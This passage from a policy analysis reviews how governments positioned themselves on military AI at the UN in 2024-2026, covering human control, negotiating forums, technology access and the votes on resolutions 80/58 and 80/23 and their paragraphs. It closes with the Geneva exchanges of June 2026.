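The Netherlands said that no single level of control suits every system, and that more human control does not make AI more responsible. A crew defending its ship against incoming missiles may have no time to approve each interception, while staff planning a strike for the next day have hours. This is a good argument against a uniform rule. But the Dutch position lets the state using the system decide how much control the context requires, and that state could decide that very little is enough.

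Russia rejected both terms because they "generally have no legal bearing" and, in its view, only politicise the discussion. It wanted humans to control AI-based weapons, with each state choosing the method. Its examples include limits on the types of target and on where and for how long a system operates. These limits could be strict, but Russia also wrote that "a human operator or an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. It didn't say that a person must run the upper-level system, so one machine supervising another might be enough. Russia separately recommended an emergency stop at the operator's command, which would still let a person stop any system that had one.

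The complaint that nobody has defined these terms is fair, and some supporters share it. Indonesia backed meaningful human control but wrote that states must still agree on what "meaningful" entails in practice. The United Nations summary also records a view that the concept could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military uses. No government in the annex made that objection in those words, but Russia came close when it said that definitions should not limit technological progress. So did France, which wanted appropriate control "without restricting the capabilities" of a system. Some restriction is unavoidable, though, because a person who can stop an attack will sometimes stop or delay one that the software would have carried out.

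Other governments avoided the contested adjectives. China wanted weapons "under human control", India wanted human judgement and oversight, and Israel wanted a responsible chain of human command. Egypt doubted official assurances, observing that governments claim to keep control as a matter of doctrine but may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous. It also wanted talks to concentrate on command and target selection before logistics and intelligence, two uses it considered less disruptive.

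Seven nuclear-armed states appear in the annex, counting Israel, which doesn't acknowledge its arsenal. Of these, only Pakistan and the United Kingdom mentioned nuclear weapons. Pakistan supported meaningful human control over decisions to use them, and the United Kingdom promised to keep its own under "human political control" at all times. China, France, India, Israel and Russia did not mention them, although Japan recalled that France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

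### Rules, and who should write them

Iran wanted legally binding arrangements instead of voluntary norms. El Salvador also wanted binding commitments but thought technology was moving faster than law, so it wanted to start with standards of responsible behaviour and build the commitments on them later. Austria, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan wanted a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems. For other military AI, Austria expected agreed norms and standards to emerge from existing discussions.

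The Republic of Korea, which co-sponsored the resolution, considered it premature to adopt binding rules before states agreed on what responsible use means. Russia, the resolution's chief opponent, called even voluntary norms premature. Israel asked for an "incremental" approach, with practical steps such as legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. The United Kingdom suggested new communication channels to prevent misunderstandings and arms control agreements that take account of AI.

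A treaty would give governments legal grounds to complain when another state broke its promises. It would achieve much less if the main military powers stayed out, and France stressed that the states that develop and use these systems must take part. El Salvador's sequence might bring in more of these states at the start, but nothing would oblige them to take the second step.

Governments also disagreed about where to hold the talks:

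- **A new UN process.** Singapore was "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group, which every UN member could join. Egypt wanted a single new platform under the UN but didn't specify its form.
- **The Disarmament Commission.** All UN members belong to this body, which discusses disarmament and recommends guidelines. Pakistan, Russia and the Republic of Korea saw a role for it.
- **The Conference on Disarmament.** This forum of 65 states in Geneva negotiates treaties, but has completed none since the 1990s. Pakistan wanted it to take up the nuclear and strategic risks of AI.
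- **The expert group on LAWS.** Russia called this the best forum. Egypt replied that the group doesn't include every state, lacks the mandate for so broad a subject and has made little progress.

Pakistan offered the most detailed plan and preferred to use existing bodies for now. The Conference would work on nuclear risks, the Disarmament Commission would draft guidelines on confidence-building, and the expert group would continue its work on LAWS. The First Committee would receive regular reports from the Secretary-General and could eventually set up a working group to negotiate, for example, a UN register of military AI. The plan would use each body's expertise, but small delegations would have to follow the subject in four bodies.

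The choice of forum also affects what states can agree on. The Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament and the expert group all work by consensus, so any one government can block a result. Pakistan considers the consensus rule an advantage of the Conference because it protects every state's vital security interests. The General Assembly can decide by vote. Russia could block the new rules it opposes in the forums it prefers. France also asked for consensus, in a dedicated process that the First Committee might host.

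Mexico and Egypt wanted any wider discussion to include lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which Egypt called the most pressing threat from military AI. The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea concentrated on other military uses of AI, as the General Assembly had asked. Discussing LAWS and other uses together would stop states from treating a targeting tool and the weapon it guides as unrelated problems. It would also bring in the dispute over LAWS, which governments have failed to settle in more than ten years of talks.

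China and Russia agree more about procedure than about substance. Both want weapons under human control, talks open to all states and decisions based on wide agreement, and neither wants rules that hold back technology. But Russia opposed new restrictions and new forums, whereas China called for "clear guidelines", welcomed inclusive platforms and wanted governance frameworks with universal participation, though it didn't say whether these should be binding. In its own English text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China also asks for a testing system "based on AI risk levels". Those words, which are missing from the UN translation, suggest that China could accept standards that vary with a system's risk, which would differ from Russia's position.

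### Access to technology

Many developing countries feared that rules meant to prevent misuse would also keep useful technology from them. Egypt objected to "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" and to discriminatory export controls. India wanted states to regulate uses of AI, not the technology or its components, and not to restrict access for development. Indonesia opposed conditions that limit equitable access and asked for technology transfer, joint research and training.

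The Republic of Korea and Chile wanted controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". Chile added that such controls shouldn't reduce access in civilian fields, and Peru likewise asked for both non-proliferation of military AI and fair access to knowledge. It is difficult to restrict only military uses because, as Japan noted, it has become extremely hard to tell civilian technology from security technology. For example, limits on selling computing equipment to armies might also keep it from hospitals.

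Developing countries shared these concerns but disagreed about how to address them. Iran wanted binding rules, Pakistan preferred existing forums, Egypt wanted a new forum, and India did not name one. Mexico wanted AI to serve peaceful purposes rather than "a more efficient military machine", while India wanted discussions "anchored in military reality". El Salvador wrote that Latin American and Caribbean countries lag behind in technology and expertise, and need to develop national positions before they can engage actively in the debate.

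Countries have also addressed military AI through regional groups and meetings. In June 2024 Chile and Costa Rica organised a workshop for twelve Latin American and Caribbean states, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. That October, defence ministers from the Americas adopted the Mendoza Declaration, which recommends ethical use of AI, shared standards and measures to build trust. Southeast Asian defence ministers promised in February 2025 to promote accountable and responsible use and to exchange good practices. NATO members already had six principles, including lawfulness and reducing bias.

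Indonesia saw regional cooperation as a foundation for wider agreement. Neighbours who already work together can agree more easily but may need the agreement less. No government cited a comparable declaration for South Asia or the Middle East.

The table compares eleven of the printed submissions. "Silent" means only that the state did not address the point there.

| State | "Responsible" use | Existing law | Human control | Rules and forum |
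|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supports | Humanitarian law applies; silent on human rights law | Required for weapons | New guidelines; inclusive platforms, none named |
| Egypt | Supports | Humanitarian law applies; silent on human rights law | Required throughout the life cycle | LAWS treaty; single new UN platform |
| India | Supports | Humanitarian law applies fully; silent on human rights law | Judgement and oversight | "Appropriate" regulation; silent on forum |
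| Indonesia | Silent on the phrase | Both apply | "Meaningful", but needs defining | Legal and regulatory frameworks; UN talks, no body named |
| Iran | Rejects; prefers "peaceful" | Too early to say it fully applies | Silent | Binding rules; UN, by consensus |
| Mexico | Only if tied to legality and accountability | Both apply | "Meaningful" | LAWS treaty and wider frameworks; silent on forum for the latter |
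| Netherlands | Supports | Both apply | "Context-appropriate" | Flexible safeguards; silent on UN forum |
| Pakistan | Supports | Humanitarian law applies; silent on human rights law | "Meaningful" for nuclear use | LAWS treaty and guidelines; several existing bodies |
| Republic of Korea | Supports | Both apply | "Appropriate human involvement" | Too early for binding rules; First Committee and Disarmament Commission |
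| Russia | Rejects | Sufficient; human rights alone cannot justify limits | Required, but states choose the method | No new rules; LAWS group and Disarmament Commission |
| Singapore | Supports | Humanitarian law applies; silent on human rights law | Silent | Silent on binding rules; open to a new working group |

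## What the First Committee did next

In 2025 governments chose none of the forums they had suggested in their submissions. That October the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea submitted a second draft resolution to the First Committee, and its main new element was a three-day meeting in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58. On the same day it adopted resolution 80/23, a separate and far more contested text on AI in nuclear command.

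### One meeting instead of a process

Guterres had recommended "concrete steps" towards "a dedicated and inclusive process". In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly decided to convene "informal exchanges" where states could "further share perspectives" on his report, including its proposals for next steps. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which quotes the resolution on its page for the Geneva meeting, would then write a "factual summary" for the First Committee's session in autumn 2026.

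The meeting was inclusive. All member and observer states could take part fully, and so could international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. It was also dedicated solely to military AI. But it was hardly a process, because it was a single meeting at which delegates had no power to negotiate or decide anything. UN staff would write the summary, so delegates didn't even have to agree on what they had discussed.

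Before the vote, the committee's secretary said the plan was for two three-hour sessions a day, at an estimated total cost of $77,600, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record. The sessions would total 18 hours, which would give each of the UN's 193 members between five and six minutes if each spoke once and no one else spoke.

On the same morning, the committee approved without a vote the arrangements for a permanent UN mechanism on the security of information and communications technology. These included a five-day plenary session most years, thematic groups and a review conference every fifth year. States had prepared for the mechanism in a working group that ran from 2021 to 2025. Guterres probably had something similar in mind for military AI, but governments had been discussing cybersecurity at the UN for much longer.

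### "Step by step"

The Dutch delegate told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches. The sponsors therefore proposed to go "step by step", at a pace that every state could manage. They did not "presume a fixed endpoint" and wanted states to define one together as their understanding grew. The Korean delegate described the Geneva exchanges as part of the same gradual process.

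A meeting with no fixed endpoint suited governments that wanted quite different things, because it ruled out none of their plans. Pakistan, which had preferred to work through existing bodies, joined as a sponsor of the draft. So did Indonesia, which wanted legal and regulatory frameworks, and Singapore, which was open to a new working group. Egypt, which had asked for a single new UN platform, voted for the whole draft and for every paragraph put to a separate vote.

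Some of the draft's supporters found its wording weak. Egypt belonged to the core group that worked on the text, but its delegate said that human control should not appear in "a thinned out manner" where human life is at stake. Egypt also didn't want the draft to give AI's opportunities the same weight as its dangers. Mexico complained that clear references to human control had met resistance, and objected that the sponsors kept using "responsible" before member states had agreed what the word means.

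Another drawback of leaving the outcome of the talks open was that the text did not rule out results that some governments feared, even if the openness could reassure undecided ones. The United States made roughly this objection.

### The votes, and the reasons for them

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166 votes in favour, but the committee's report refers readers to the official list for voting patterns. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

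The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 votes to 5 in the full Assembly, with 5 abstentions. The same ten states voted against or abstained. The resolution received slightly more support than the 159 votes of a year earlier, even though the United States and Israel, which had supported the first resolution in committee, opposed the second, and Argentina moved to abstaining.

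Russia gave the longest explanation, much of which repeated its written submission, including the objection to "responsible use". It added that the draft exaggerated the risks of AI and that AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation. It also criticized the Geneva meeting, saying that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost and that the sponsors had not made clear how observers would take part or what status the final report would have. Russia feared a repeat of consultations in New York in May 2025, where, it said, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

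The worry about repetition was reasonable, since states had just set out their views in writing. The complaint about procedure was weaker, because the draft did say who could attend, and a factual summary by UN staff would bind nobody and needed no approval from states. The sponsors had spoken before these objections were raised and did not reply to them at the meeting, so their answer has to be inferred from the draft itself.

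Iran repeated that it was too early to say that international law fully applies to military AI, and asked for a comprehensive study first. It also did not want a few countries to monopolise the technology. Belarus said that the draft left key concepts undefined and failed to distinguish between conventional, chemical and other weapons. Like Russia, it preferred the expert group on LAWS and the Disarmament Commission as forums. Israel and Argentina spoke at the meeting but did not explain their votes on this draft.

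### Which paragraphs divided states

The committee voted separately on fourteen paragraphs. The figures below come from the official list, and the paragraphs' subjects come from the text or from delegates' descriptions of it.

| Part of the draft | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, 1st paragraph | The 2024 resolution | 151–1–6 | Russia |
| Preamble, 2nd paragraph | International law, including human rights law | 145–1–11 | United States |
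| Preamble, 3rd paragraph | "Responsible" use | 148–2–7 | Iran, Russia |
| Preamble, 6th paragraph | Risks | 150–0–8 | None |
| Preamble, 9th paragraph | Risks | 149–2–7 | Russia, United States |
| Preamble, 10th paragraph | "Responsible" use | 147–2–8 | Iran, Russia |
| Preamble, 15th paragraph | Summits and other exchanges outside the UN | 146–0–10 | None |
| Paragraph 1 | International law, including human rights law | 144–1–12 | United States |
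| Paragraph 3 | Risks | 148–1–7 | United States |
| Paragraph 4 | Summits and other exchanges outside the UN | 149–0–7 | None |
| Paragraph 7 | "Responsible" use; role of civil society and industry | 144–3–9 | Iran, Russia, United States |
| Paragraph 8 | "Responsible" use | 147–3–4 | Iran, Russia, United States |
| Paragraph 9 | Informal exchanges and summary | 148–3–6 | Argentina, Russia, United States |
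| Paragraph 10 | Three-day meeting, open to outsiders | 143–4–7 | Argentina, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Whole draft | | 163–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

No paragraph came close to being rejected. The paragraphs received fewer votes in favour than the whole draft, mainly because about 20 fewer delegations took part in most of the paragraph votes.

The most contested paragraph fixed the length of the Geneva meeting and opened it to outsiders. Argentina and Israel, which had opposed the 2024 request for the Secretary-General's report, voted against the paragraph. Paraguay abstained, although it had co-sponsored the draft.

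The two paragraphs that mention human rights law drew the most abstentions. India abstained on both, though it voted for the resolution as a whole. Its delegate said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, that India does not accept human rights obligations in such conflict, and that the subject is outside the committee's remit. This statement explains why India had left human rights law out of its written submission.

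Despite the dispute over the phrase "responsible application", only Iran and Russia voted against the two preambular paragraphs on it. Mexico abstained on the first of these and on the paragraph about exchanges outside the UN, because it thought the sponsors were presenting talks among small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive. China voted for all fourteen paragraphs, as it had for all thirteen in 2024.

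### How the United States changed sides

In 2024 the United States sponsored the first resolution and voted for every contested paragraph, including the one on human rights law. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. In November 2025 the US delegation voted against the new draft as a whole. Of its fourteen contested paragraphs, the delegation opposed eight, abstained on five and supported one.

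The US delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegation also rejected any mention of human rights law.

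The objection is hard to defend as a description of resolution 80/58, because the Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters and had asked for 18 hours of discussion and a summary. It is more reasonable as a prediction, since several governments wanted binding rules and hoped that UN talks would eventually produce them. But the United States could have attended and argued against such rules, as Russia later did. It also did not object to every UN discussion of a military technology, since it had joined the consensus on the permanent cybersecurity mechanism that same morning. That mechanism works by consensus, so any government can block a decision, which may be one reason the United States treated it differently.

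The US delegate did not reject safeguards for military AI. The United States said its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI, and it welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN. Paragraph 4, the only contested paragraph it supported, is consistent with that preference, because Russia had criticised the paragraph for promoting the REAIM summits, which are held outside the UN. The US reversal therefore mainly concerned the UN's role and human rights law.

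Klare writes for the magazine of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. He connects the vote to Trump's call for the United States to win a race for "global dominance" in AI, and to technology executives' claim that even mild international controls threaten their work. The delegate's remark about innovation supports the first connection. The second is weaker, because at least one large company, Microsoft, had asked the Secretary-General for international norms.

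The United States also voted against the two other AI resolutions that reached the Assembly from the First Committee on 1 December. The resolution on LAWS passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Many more states declined to support the one on nuclear command.

### Nuclear command

Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23, in which the Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command and control systems, including those that use AI. "Demanded" is far stronger than the "encourages" and "calls upon" of the 2024 resolution, though no more binding. According to Klare, resolution 80/23 also encourages states to study together the dangers of bringing AI into these systems.

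The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The General Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it in the Assembly.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the draft in committee. Six voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had supported the broader resolution, 80/58, and France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had co-sponsored it. These five states supported discussing military AI in general but did not support a demand about their own nuclear forces.

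The vote list does not include reasons, so the motives are partly guesswork. France and the United Kingdom had already promised human control of nuclear decisions, so they are very unlikely to have objected to that principle. The scope of the demand probably mattered more. A promise about the launch decision need not cover the software behind it, but resolution 80/23 addressed command systems as a whole, which governments keep secret and are often modernising. The resolution also tied the demand to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states rarely like other countries to press that goal on them.

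China, India and Pakistan may have abstained because they did not want to vote against human control but did not want to accept the demand either. This seems most likely for Pakistan, which had endorsed meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons in its submission. Pakistan also voted for one of the two paragraphs on which the committee voted separately, and abstained on the other.

Alliances also mattered. None of NATO's 32 members voted for the draft in committee; three opposed it and 29 abstained. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, the two sponsors of resolution 80/58, abstained, as did Japan. All of these governments rely to some extent on American nuclear weapons for their defence. Australia also relies on them but voted in favour.

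*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, makes a similar point. It describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The voting bears this out, since the nuclear-armed states, whose systems the Assembly wanted humans to control, withheld their support.

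### Geneva, June 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The UN held its own exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. Governments and non-governmental organisations attended, and officials and academics gave expert presentations. Russia attended although it had voted against holding the meeting, but the United States did not.

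The absence of the United States was awkward because one of the main examples was the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. Participants also discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many speakers raised the same concerns about speed, unintended escalation and civilian deaths that outside contributors had put to Guterres in 2025. Most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare, but many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

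The options for responding varied widely:

- a legally binding ban on the use of AI in targeting systems
- a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people
- exchanges of information between governments

The first two would go well beyond the usual proposals on LAWS, because they could cover software that only suggests a target to a human officer. Armed forces already use such software, so broad agreement is unlikely. Information exchanges would require much less of governments, although governments would have to disclose something about what they use and how.

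Participants reached no consensus on any of these. Klare reports that Russia was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, a position consistent with its submission the year before. The Assembly had also not given the meeting the power to settle the matter. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, South Korea's ambassador, suggested that governments spend the months before the autumn session working out what the Assembly might do next.

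### The third resolution

The First Committee met again in October 2026, when the Office for Disarmament Affairs was due to give it the summary of the Geneva exchanges. By the beginning of November, the UN had adopted a Dutch-Korean resolution on military AI for the third year in a row, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The page lists "structured dialogue" as a keyword. This may be the name of the next step after the informal exchanges, but a keyword is weak evidence of what states agreed to.

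The early date suggests that the adoption took place in the First Committee, since the full Assembly voted on the two earlier resolutions in December. The Assembly has probably taken up the third by now, since CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that it had adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, another First Committee subject.
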